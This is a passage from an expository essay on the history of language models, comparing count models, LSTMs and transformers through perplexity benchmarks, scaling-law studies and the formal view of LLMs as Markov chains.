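The gate f sets how much of the old value to keep, and the gate i sets how much of the new value g to add. If f stays close to 1, a value can last for hundreds of steps, and so can the correction passed back through those steps during training.

### One test from 2012 to 2020

Researchers compared these designs on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of *Wall Street Journal* text. The standard version has about 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. It has a 10,000-word vocabulary, no capital letters or punctuation, and placeholders for numbers and rarer words.

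| Model | Year | Training text | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 2012 | Penn Treebank | 141.2 | 7.14 |
| Recurrent network | 2012 | Penn Treebank | 124.7 | 6.96 |
| Deep recurrent network | 2013 | Penn Treebank | 107.5 | 6.75 |
| LSTM without dropout | 2014 | Penn Treebank | 114.5 | 6.84 |
| Large LSTM with dropout | 2014 | Penn Treebank | 78.4 | 6.29 |
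| AWD-LSTM | 2017 | Penn Treebank | 57.3 | 5.84 |
| Standard LSTM, carefully tuned | 2019 | Penn Treebank | 54.6 | 5.77 |
| Transformer-XL | 2019 | Penn Treebank | 54.5 | 5.77 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 2019 | Penn Treebank | 50.1 | 5.65 |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 2019 | Web text | 65.85 | 6.04 |
| GPT-2, largest version | 2019 | Web text | 35.76 | 5.16 |
| GPT-3, largest version | 2020 | Mostly web text | 20.5 | 4.36 |

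*Character-Aware Neural Language Models* (Kim, Jernite and colleagues, 2015) collected the earliest of these figures. The loss fell by about 1.5 bits per word from the 5-gram to the Mogrifier LSTM on the same training text. Goodman's improvements to counting, combined, had reduced the loss by one bit on his smallest text and by less on larger ones.

Much of the progress came from better training methods, with little change in design. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) dealt with overfitting, in which a network fits the details of its training text so closely that it predicts new text worse. It used dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's internal numbers to zero during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Earlier attempts to use dropout in recurrent networks had failed because the noise it added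 built up from word to word. Zaremba and colleagues applied it only to the connections between layers, not to those from one word to the next. Without dropout, their best LSTM had 200 units per layer, and larger ones overfitted. With dropout, they could use 1,500 units per layer, and the loss fell by 0.55 bits. Switching from a simple recurrent network to an LSTM without dropout had lowered the loss by only 0.12 bits.

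Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, reached 57.3 with further techniques of this kind, and 52.8 with a neural version of the cache that Goodman had tested. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017) reported that properly tuned standard LSTMs beat several newer designs whose inventors had claimed to improve on them. On a chart of record scores, progress that came largely from tuning would have appeared to come from those designs.

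*Mogrifier LSTM* (Melis, Kočiský and Blunsom, 2019) is the source for both the tuned LSTM in the table and the paper's own variant, in which the current word and the previous state adjust each other before the usual update. The paper also quotes the published result for Transformer-XL, a transformer that was already among the best models on larger texts. On the Penn Treebank, Transformer-XL only tied with the standard LSTM. The groups tuned their models differently, so this isn't a clean comparison, but nobody could have told from this test which design would soon dominate.

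The GPT models break the series. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages, roughly 8,000 times as much as the Penn Treebank provides, and tested it on the Treebank without training it on that data. The smallest version, with 117 million parameters, did worse than the LSTM of 2017. The versions with 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters scored 47.33, 40.31 and 35.76, respectively.

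The web-trained models also had a handicap, because the Treebank's odd formatting differed from their training text. The placeholder for rare words, for example, occurred only 26 times in GPT-2's training text. Radford and colleagues reversed some of the formatting before the test, which improved perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 also predicts pieces of words, so they divided its total loss on the text by the number of words to get a comparable figure.

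Training data taken from the web may include the text used to test the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, omits five standard tests because much or all of their text was in the training data. It keeps the Penn Treebank because it predates the modern internet. That lowers the risk but doesn't remove it, since people can put old text online later.

### Shakespeare and Linux

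Most people judged text generators by their output. In May 2015 Karpathy published samples from LSTMs that generated text one character at a time, and the post added to a debate over whether strong AI was near. One network, trained for a few hours on about 4.6 million characters of Shakespeare's works, produced speakers' names, line breaks and speeches such as "They would be ruled after this chamber". Karpathy joked that he could barely tell the samples from real Shakespeare.

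Two days later, in *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, Goldberg ran a plain count model on the same file. The program took about 30 lines of code and used no smoothing. In its table, "t" always followed "Firs", and "w" followed "ello" 82 per cent of the time.

With two characters of context, the output was nonsense ("Fif thad yourty"). With four, most of the words were English. With ten, Goldberg judged the output "on par" with Karpathy's samples. This was one expert's impression, without a blind test, but anyone who compares the two can see why he thought so.

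Copying explains part of the count model's success. Many ten-character sequences occur only once or twice in the file, and after such a sequence the program can only continue as Shakespeare did. It joins real fragments where they share ten characters. One of its speeches ends "ere we come to be a man. Drown thyself?", and the words from "be a man" onwards come from *Othello*.

The same program can write passable Shakespeare but would be useless for predicting new text. Without smoothing, it gives zero probability to any character that never followed the preceding ten characters in the training file. The loss on such a character is infinite, so the average loss over any text that contains one is also infinite, which is the worst possible score.

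Samples can also make a model look worse than it is. Zaremba and colleagues' LSTM with dropout was far better than any count model on the Penn Treebank, but when prompted with "the meaning of life is", it generated the phrase "only if an end would be of the whole supplier".

Goldberg was impressed by a different part of Karpathy's post, about networks trained on the Linux source code. Their output was well indented, and its brackets opened and closed in the right order. A closing bracket may match an opening bracket hundreds of characters earlier. With ten characters of context, Goldberg's count model produced what he called junk. With 20 it did much better, but it still couldn't keep brackets and indentation in order. Goldberg noted that a programmer could add a rule for tracking open brackets, but the LSTM had apparently learned to track them from the text alone.

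The comparison on Linux code was less even than the one on Shakespeare, because Karpathy's networks had trained on 474 megabytes of code and Goldberg's count model on 6.2 megabytes. Goldberg also made his conclusion conditional on Karpathy's examples not having been specially chosen.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei soon ran a fairer test in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015). They trained LSTMs and count models with Kneser-Ney smoothing on the same two texts, *War and Peace* and a Linux file of exactly the same length as Goldberg's. The table gives the losses on unseen text, converted to bits per character.

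| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, 1 character of context | 3.46 | 3.90 |
| Counts, 3 characters | 2.19 | 2.08 |
| Counts, 5 characters | 1.78 | 1.58 |
| Counts, 7 characters | 1.72 | 1.42 |
| Counts, 9 characters | 1.72 | 1.35 |
| Counts, 20 characters | 1.72 | 1.28 |
| Best LSTM | 1.56 | 1.21 |

The LSTM predicted both texts better than the count models did, though its file was at most 11 megabytes and the largest count model's was 3 gigabytes. Its lead was 0.16 bits on the novel and 0.07 on the code. The samples had suggested a larger lead on the code, since the count model's literary prose looked as good as the network's and its code looked clearly worse. Readers easily notice misplaced brackets, but brackets are a small fraction of the characters, so fixing them lowers the loss less than making many slightly better guesses about ordinary letters, which no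 reader would notice in a sample.

To find out what the LSTM had learned, Karpathy and colleagues tested how well it predicted closing braces, the curly brackets that end a block of code. They sorted the braces in the test file by distance from the matching opening brace. Within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the count model. At greater distances, the opening brace was outside the count model's context, so the count model's predictions stayed at a constant baseline. The LSTM gave the correct brace a much higher probability between 20 and about 60 characters, and its advantage then slowly faded.

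"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" (2015) described individual memory cells with recognisable functions. One tracked the length of the current line. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training had propagated errors back through only 100 characters. In a blog post the same year, Andrej Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of cells had an interpretable role.

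The samples also contained long-range mistakes. The generated Linux code used undefined variables, and a network trained on a mathematics textbook began a proof and ended it as a lemma. Bracket matching was therefore real evidence that the networks could do something a fixed-window counter cannot, but weak evidence that they could program or do mathematics. A useful test of a new generator counts how often it reproduces a regularity that the older method cannot represent, rather than relying on an impressive page of output.

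### Could anyone have predicted this from the count models?

In 2003, the record of the count models could have led a researcher to underestimate the value of longer contexts, because count tables extracted much less information from a long context than it contained. On the Brown corpus, Bengio and colleagues found that perplexity with Kneser-Ney smoothing was 323 for 3-grams and 321 for both 4-grams and 5-grams. When they gave their neural network four words of context instead of two, its perplexity fell from 293 to 279 on the same text. The results on *War and Peace* show this more clearly. Count models gained nothing after the seventh character, and the LSTM was still 0.16 bits better.

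The other direction was to use more text. Count models were still improving as the amount of text grew, and the curve gave a fair idea of what another doubling would do for them, but nobody could have predicted from it that another method would gain 1.5 bits more from the same 929,000 words.

Even the first neural results were misleading. The advantage of Bengio's network fell from 0.31 bits to 0.10 as the training text grew, much as the gain from Goodman's word clusters had. The larger network had made only five passes through its text and showed no sign of overfitting, so more training might have helped. But a careful reader could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were just another way to make up for a lack of data, and that their advantage would disappear on large texts. Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) cites an equally discouraging result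 from the Penn Treebank, where a neural network without recurrence scored 141.8, no better than the 5-gram model.

The best clue at the time came from experiments, separate from these curves, in which people predicted text better than count models did. These experiments did not show which method would close the gap, or when.

Researchers who extrapolated from neural networks had similar trouble. Karpathy and colleagues compared a small LSTM with one that had 26 times as many parameters. The larger one made about 44,000 fewer errors on *War and Peace*, but a count model with at most nine characters of context could have avoided 36,000 of those errors. The researchers took this as some evidence that progress might require new designs and not just larger networks. They were partly right, since a new design did arrive. But their largest network had about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a thousandth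 as many as GPT-2, and within the GPT-2 family a 13-fold increase in size alone cut the loss on the Penn Treebank by 0.88 bits.

Melis and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that scaling up would not solve the problem of generalisation. They chose to work with small texts, where a model has to make the most of limited evidence. GPT-3's later score doesn't refute them on that point, because GPT-3 had vastly more evidence. However, the small-text record was a badly misleading guide to how well language models would soon predict text. With dynamic evaluation, in which a model keeps training on the test text, the Mogrifier LSTM reached a perplexity of 44.8. More than two years later, *The Importance of the Current Input in Sequence Modeling* (Oliva and Lago-Fernández, 2021) set a new record of 44.61 for models without outside data, an improvement of 0.006 bits per word.

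This apparent ceiling arose mainly because researchers had run out of information they could extract from less than a million words of training text. It coincided with the perplexity of about 45 implied by Shannon's rough estimate of one bit per letter, but GPT-3 had already reached 20.5.

The slowdown of count models is therefore poor evidence that transformers will slow down, because it came from the way count tables use text. It is equally poor evidence that a better method will always turn up, since nothing in the count models' record indicated that one would. The Penn Treebank series also can't show how much of the later progress came from the transformer itself, because GPT-2 differed from the LSTMs in design, size and training text.

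## Experiments that scale old and new designs side by side

Researchers train old and new models on the same text with a range of compute budgets to separate the effect of a model's design from the effects of its size and training text. They then compare how each model's predictions improve with compute. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM of the 2010s grows with compute. However, some newer recurrent networks predict text about as well as transformers do, so not all recurrent networks share the LSTM's weaknesses.

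### What an exponent means

If researchers choose a good combination of model size and training data for each compute budget, the scaling law takes a simpler form:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is compute, E is irreducible loss, and A and α are again fitted constants. The second term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Scaling studies usually give loss in nats, units based on natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

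Suppose two designs both have a loss of 4.9 nats, of which 1.9 are irreducible and 3.0 reducible. The reducible loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the first design and 0.067 for the second. Ten times as much compute multiplies the first design's reducible loss by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, and the second's by 0.86, so their total losses fall to 4.3 and 4.5. This small difference compounds as compute grows. To halve its reducible loss, the first design needs about 1,700 times as much compute and the second about 31,000 times as much. Both designs keep improving with more compute, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

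Exponents from different papers are often not comparable, because some researchers fit the whole loss to a power of compute, without a separate term for the irreducible loss. This gives a smaller exponent than fitting only the reducible part, even if the measurements are the same. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted the whole loss for transformers and found an exponent of 0.050 for compute. Its exponent for the number of parameters was 0.076, which means that doubling a model's size cuts the loss by about 5 per cent if data and training time are ample.

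### LSTMs and transformers on the same web text

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on C4, a public collection of web text. Both designs used the same tokens and passages of 128 tokens, and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, separately for each design.

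The LSTMs followed a strong recipe from 2017, except that the researchers left out dropout. Dropout had greatly improved LSTMs on the small Penn Treebank, but it was harmful on plentiful web text. In a test with one size of LSTM, the loss was 6.5 nats with dropout and 5.9 without it. LSTMs with one layer also did better than LSTMs with two.

The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, after subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats. An LSTM would therefore need about 24 times as much compute to match a transformer's improvement from ten times as much.

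Gundlach and colleagues report the gap at two levels of reducible loss, 3.4 and 2.5 nats. These correspond to total losses of 5.3 and 4.4 nats, or perplexities of about 200 and 81 per token. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the higher loss and 29 times as much to reach the lower one. They estimate a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

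The published fits also give the losses at different compute budgets. The last column shows how many times less compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained on that row's budget.

| Compute (operations) | LSTM loss (nats) | Transformer loss (nats) | Transformer's compute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 times |
| 10^17 | 4.78 | 4.16 | 14 times |
| 10^19 | 4.02 | 3.37 | 49 times |
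| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 times |

The difference in loss stays near 0.6 nats throughout, while the difference in compute grows about 50-fold. Because both curves flatten, the LSTM needs ever more compute to make up the same 0.6 nats. The transformer's lead could therefore seem stable or rapidly growing, depending on whether people look only at losses or only at compute.

A small-scale comparison would have greatly understated the gap. A researcher with 10^16 operations would have measured a roughly sevenfold advantage for the transformer and might have assumed it was the same at every scale. If the fitted curves also held for much smaller models, they would cross at about 10^13 operations, where the transformer would have no advantage. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some future designs may do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones, so researchers with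 little compute could easily discard them.

The lower half of the table is an extrapolation. Training an LSTM with 20.5 million parameters on 40 tokens per parameter takes about 10^17 operations, but by the published fit, an LSTM needs about 8 × 10^17 to reach a loss of 4.4 nats. The factor of 29 therefore probably depends on extending the LSTM's curve somewhat beyond its largest run, and the factor of 77 certainly does. Even the smallest factor, 7.9, drops to 5.9 when calculated from individual training curves.

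The experiment may also have been unfair to either design. The LSTM's training propagated errors back through only 32 tokens, and researchers know far less about scaling LSTMs than about scaling transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the 128-token passages gave the transformer little chance to use its direct access to distant text.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with contexts of 1,024 tokens and measured the loss at different positions. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. One would expect this if the LSTM's fixed-size summary of the earlier text gradually loses details that the transformer can still look up.

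### Other estimates of the transformer's advantage

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used historical results instead of new training runs. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 that were tested on Wikipedia text or the Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods have the same effect as multiplying a model's size and data by a constant factor every year.

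They estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The estimate barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25, because their formula gives the transformer a fixed percentage reduction in reducible loss. The method could therefore hardly have detected an advantage that grows a lot with scale. They also tried formulas with changing exponents, which fitted the historical data about equally well, so the data could not show whether the advantage grows.

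In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) estimate that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50. Both figures come from translation results in the paper that introduced the transformer. The factor of 20 comes from a transformer that matched or beat earlier systems with about a twentieth of the training compute. The factor of 50 comes from comparing a larger transformer with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. Neither figure measures how well an LSTM and a transformer predict ordinary text.

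Gundlach and colleagues compare their factor of 77 with a factor of 60 that they attribute to Ho and colleagues. The factor of 60 comes from an earlier comparison of English-to-French translation systems, which Ho and colleagues cite alongside their own much lower estimate. Its closeness to 77 is therefore weaker support for Gundlach and colleagues' result than it seems. By all of these estimates, the transformer saved a substantial amount of compute, but only the experiment with matched LSTMs directly measured whether the saving grows.

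### How much other progress there was

The same disagreement affects estimates of overall progress. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with an interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. They warn against taking this number literally, because no comparison in their data shows a gain even half as large. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to better methods.

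Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild that total from individual innovations. They extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and arrived at a saving of 3,360 times. The change from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most additional compute on larger models, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size. The remaining innovations together contributed only 2.6. At 10^16 operations, the total saving might be only about 20 times.

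These totals are very uncertain. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by up to 25 per cent can move the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 operations. Epoch AI also warns, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that relaxing some assumptions can change such estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

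The experiments showed much less progress within the transformer family. To measure it, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by reversing four later changes, including the way the network represents word order. Its exponent was 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, and the modern version needed only 1.33 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 nats. Individual training curves gave a factor of 2.7. Testing the changes one at a time and multiplying the results would have given 3.55. The researchers compare testing changes one at a time to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in a Model T.

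Better training text may have mattered more than these changes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined a representative training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a representative text collection from each year. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy question sets. At 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that careful filtering probably helps small models most and that many design improvements help only at larger scales. Ho and colleagues could not separate better text from better methods, so some of the progress they measured may have come from data.

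Comparing new models with an old text generator such as an LSTM can make progress appear to continue after designers have stopped finding improvements. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this makes the model twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If developers keep training such models with growing budgets, the advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at two, so measured progress is zero, but the advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year.

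### Whether recurrent networks were exhausted

The comparison with 2017-style LSTMs doesn't settle whether recurrent networks had reached a limit or researchers had stopped improving them. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) tested xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM. One of the five researchers, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM, and three of the five work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM.

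The xLSTM study trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on up to two trillion tokens of filtered web text. The largest run used 8.5 × 10^22 operations, nearly a million times as many as the largest old-style LSTM in the experiment on C4. At every compute budget it compared, xLSTM had a lower loss than a standard transformer.

The two curves were almost parallel. At 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponents, fitted without subtracting the irreducible loss, were 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer, and the gap remained small at higher ratios. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by 10.3 per cent for xLSTM and 10.9 per cent for the transformer. If that small difference is real, the transformer might eventually catch up, but slightly different tuning could also explain the difference.

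Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lead to its using less compute per token. Attention relates each token to all the tokens before it, so its total compute grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network does the same amount of work at each token, however long the text is. The saved compute can go toward a larger model. When the researchers plotted loss against model size for the best model at each compute budget, both designs fell close to a single line. xLSTM's advantage also grew as they trained on longer passages.

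Beck and colleagues compared the models only on loss, and they did not include mixture-of-experts transformers or designs that combine attention with recurrence. xLSTM also differs greatly from the network that Karpathy trained on Shakespeare. It stores its memory as a table of numbers instead of a list, and it can process many positions at once during training.

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) stayed closer to the old design in *ParaRNN* and focused on training speed. The Apple researchers treat all the hidden states in a passage as unknowns in one large set of equations, instead of calculating each state from the previous one. Their program guesses every state, replaces the equations with simpler linear ones near that guess, and solves those together to get a better guess. Three rounds of this were enough for their networks. Solving the linear equations for 1,024 tokens takes about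 10 parallel steps instead of 1,024 sequential ones.

Their method was up to 665 times as fast as plain sequential processing, which let them train adapted LSTMs with 7 billion parameters. These had perplexities comparable to those of transformers of similar size. To keep the equations manageable, however, they simplified how the numbers in the hidden state affect one another, which may have made the networks less capable.

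Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, criticise that simplification and explain the old networks' poor results differently. An LSTM's memory is a list of numbers, and doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of weights that connect the old state to the new one, so designers kept it small. M²RNN's memory is a table, which can hold many more numbers without a matching increase in weights. Mishra and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in language modelling to this larger memory rather than to a different kind of calculation.

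The fixed size of a recurrent network's memory has been harder to overcome. Mishra and colleagues report that, on tasks that require finding details in earlier text, recurrent networks with list-shaped memories scored about 20 points lower than recent recurrent designs with larger memories, and that even those designs lag behind transformers. The paper's best models combine recurrent layers with attention. Replacing one layer of an existing hybrid with an M²RNN layer brought most of the benefit.

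Recurrent networks could therefore still have improved when most researchers abandoned them. Slow training and small memories had limited them, and later researchers found ways around both. The fixed-size summary is a more lasting limitation, but adding attention to the same model can compensate for it. A forecaster in 2017 who treated the LSTM's curve as the limit of recurrent networks would have underestimated them.

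### Deriving the exponent from the text

If such different designs have nearly parallel curves, the slope may depend mainly on the text. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that predicts the slope from two measurable properties of the text. The theory covers how loss falls with more training data when model size and compute are not the bottleneck.

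One property, γ (gamma), describes how much a longer context helps. Let H(n) be the uncertainty about the next token given the previous n tokens, and let H(∞) be what remains with unlimited context. The theory assumes that the difference shrinks as a power of n:

H(n) − H(∞) ∝ n^(−γ)

A larger γ means that uncertainty falls faster as the context grows.

The other property, β (beta), describes how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. In a story, "king" may make "queen" more likely a few words later, but only slightly more likely 50 words later. To measure this, the researchers count how often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart and subtract the frequency they would expect if the tokens were independent. The strongest pattern in the resulting table shrinks roughly as n^(−β).

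A model can learn from a distant token only if the connection is stronger than the random noise in its training data. With P training tokens, that noise is proportional to 1/√P. The greatest useful distance, n*, is the one at which signal and noise are equal:

n*^(−β) ∝ P^(−1/2), so n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More data therefore extends the useful context. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its remaining reducible loss comes mainly from the context it cannot yet use. Substituting n* into the formula for uncertainty gives the scaling law:

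L(P) − H(∞) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much data should make the useful context about 3.7 times as long and cut the reducible loss by about 35 per cent. On WikiText, the same increase should cut the reducible loss by about 28 per cent. The researchers trained two types of transformer on different amounts of each text, and the measured curves were consistent with the predicted slopes. When they rescaled the learning curves for different context lengths using only γ and β, the curves nearly coincided.

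The prediction relies on neural models as well as word counts. Counts of long sequences are too sparse to give γ, so the researchers estimated it from how the loss of well-trained models falls as the context gets longer. Several designs, including one that is not a transformer, gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. For WikiText, the connection between tokens followed one power law at short distances and another at long ones. The researchers used the value for distances up to about 32 tokens, because the useful context in their experiments fell within that range.

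That range is also the main limit of the evidence, because the models learned to use only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences, whereas current models can have context windows of more than 100,000 tokens. The theory also predicts the slope of the curve but not its height, so two designs with the same exponent could require very different amounts of data to reach the same loss.

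Cagnetta and colleagues do not expect the formula to apply to n-gram models, which learn too slowly from longer contexts. In Goodman's experiments, nearly 3,000 times as much text extended the useful context from two words to between four and six, making it two to three times as long. With the values of β from TinyStories and WikiText, the theory predicts that the same increase in text would make a deep network's useful context about 70 to 95 times as long. The comparison is rough because Goodman used business news and whole words, but the gap is very large.

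### What carries over between designs

The general shape of the scaling curve carries over best from old designs to new ones. Old LSTMs, transformers and xLSTM all improve roughly as a power of compute, with steadily diminishing returns and no sudden stop within the tested ranges. Someone who had studied only LSTMs could reasonably have expected the same shape from transformers.

The irreducible loss should also carry over from one design to another, provided the text and the tokens stay the same. Gundlach and colleagues found values near 1.9 nats for the LSTM and for both transformers. Other researchers have found values between about 1.7 and 2.0 on similar web text. But the estimate is an extrapolation to unlimited compute, and none of these small models came close to that loss.

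Only some designs share the same slope. Early and modern transformers had nearly the same slope, as did transformers and xLSTM, but the old LSTM's was clearly different. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep networks may share a slope set by the text, while shallow networks and count models have worse ones. They leave open whether an undiscovered design could have a better one. In an artificial language with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, already learn from less data than the group's theory would allow.

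The height of the loss curve and practical obstacles such as the LSTM's slow training don't carry over to transformers. Forecasting a transformer's loss requires measurements from transformers, preferably at scales close to the one in question.

This weakens the argument that transformers must slow down because LSTMs did, but it supports the optimistic argument less than a list of successive inventions suggests. Of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, only the move from LSTMs to transformers clearly improved the exponent. A single improvement shows that a better exponent is possible, but not how often researchers find one.

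## Is a large language model a bigger Markov chain? Proofs and measurements

Mathematically, a large language model is a Markov chain, but so is every predictor with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, good or bad. Sceptics who say that a large language model is "just a Markov chain" sometimes mean that it works like a very large table of word counts. If it does, the record of count models applies directly, and today's models should be limited by the same shortage of repeated sequences. Researchers have compared large models with count tables on ordinary text and on invented languages to find out how much they have in common.

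### Whole contexts as states

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) formally proves that a large language model is a Markov chain. The chain's state is all the text in the context window. The model's next-token probabilities depend only on that text, and adding the chosen token produces the next state, so the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current one.

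They illustrate this with a tiny model that has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three tokens. Its 14 possible states are the two sequences of length one, the four of length two and the eight of length three. Until the window is full, each step adds a token, so "01" leads to "010" or "011". Once it is full, each step also drops the oldest token, so "011" leads to "110" or "111". The researchers trained a small transformer on a sequence of 40 digits, prompted it with all 14 contexts, and wrote out its complete table of transition probabilities.

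Nobody could do this for a large model. With T tokens in the vocabulary and a window of K tokens, there are T^K different full windows. A vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 2,048, roughly the dimensions of GPT-3, give:

50,000^2,048 ≈ 10^9,623

Each of these states has about 50,000 possible successors. Zekri and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's table has about 10^9,632 non-zero entries and that its training text has 5 × 10^11 tokens. A window of 100,000 tokens raises the number of states to about 10^470,000.

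Most of these windows are gibberish, so the comparison exaggerates the problem, as it does for 5-grams. A fairer measure is how much of a real context has occurred before. *Infini-gram* searched 360 billion tokens of text for the longest match to the words before each token in new documents. The median match was six tokens long, so a table with rows of 2,048 tokens would lack an entry for almost every new passage.

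A transformer calculates every row of the table from the same parameters instead of storing the rows, so training on one context changes its predictions for many others. The model's quality depends on whether those changes improve its predictions, which the proof does not address.

The proof that a large language model is a Markov chain sets no useful limit on what the model can do. A laptop running a program that makes random choices is also a Markov chain, because its memory can hold only a finite number of patterns. Its software can still do more than Shannon's word-pair method.

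### What the proof leads to

Zekri and colleagues use the equivalence to apply existing theorems about Markov chains to language models. One result is that the chain has a single stationary distribution. This means that if a model generates text indefinitely, the probability of finding any particular sequence in its window settles at a fixed value, whatever the prompt was. How soon this happens depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. The tiny model needed about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, the probabilities had not settled after a million steps.

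This result has little practical meaning for a large model. The guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. From any starting window, the probabilities of all 10^9,623 windows must add up to one, so the smallest can't exceed 1 in 10^9,623. With a probability that low, the theorem guarantees nothing about any text a computer could ever generate. The researchers set it at one in a million in an illustration that includes three large models, which is far too high. They also suggest using the stationary distribution as a proxy for a model's understanding of language, but this distribution describes the output after the prompt has lost all influence, and people use these models by prompting them.

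Another result is more relevant to the history of count models, because it concerns how much text a model needs. Here the error is the average distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ:

error on new text ≤ error on training text + (B/√N) × √(ln(2/δ))

N is the number of training tokens. B is a constant that depends on the size of the vocabulary, the size of the model's output weights, and how strongly the parts of the text depend on one another. Quadrupling the amount of text halves the last term. If the error on the training text is zero, the text needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to T, compared with T^K for counting.

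That enormous difference rests on the strong assumption that the error is zero, which means that the model gives exactly the true probabilities in every context of the training text. Nobody knows what those probabilities are. In a version of the theorem that accounts for the network's depth, B also grows exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem shows that a model can in principle avoid the data requirements of a count table, but not how well any actual model does so.

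The researchers tested a related prediction by prompting open models with sequences from invented Markov chains, whose true probabilities they knew. They compared the models' predictions with estimates made by counting the transitions in the same sequence. Google's Gemma 2B did about as well as counting on a chain with three states, and better on one with 700. The larger chain came from a random walk, in which each state leads mostly to nearby ones. Counting requires estimating each state's transitions separately, whereas a model that recognises the pattern can apply it to every state, which probably explains much of Gemma's advantage.

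### Related and unrelated rows

Svete, Borenstein and colleagues tested this explanation more directly in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024). They generated two kinds of random n-gram language. In the first, each row of the probability table was set independently of the others. In the second, the probabilities came from vectors that many rows shared, so similar contexts had similar continuations. They trained small transformers and several other models on 50,000 strings from each language.

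The table shows how far the learned probabilities were from the true ones, on a scale where zero is perfect. The neural n-gram model resembles Bengio's 2003 network.

| Invented language | Possible contexts | Smoothed counts | Neural n-gram model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram, 16 symbols, unrelated rows | 1 million | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| 6-gram, 16 symbols, related rows | 1 million | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
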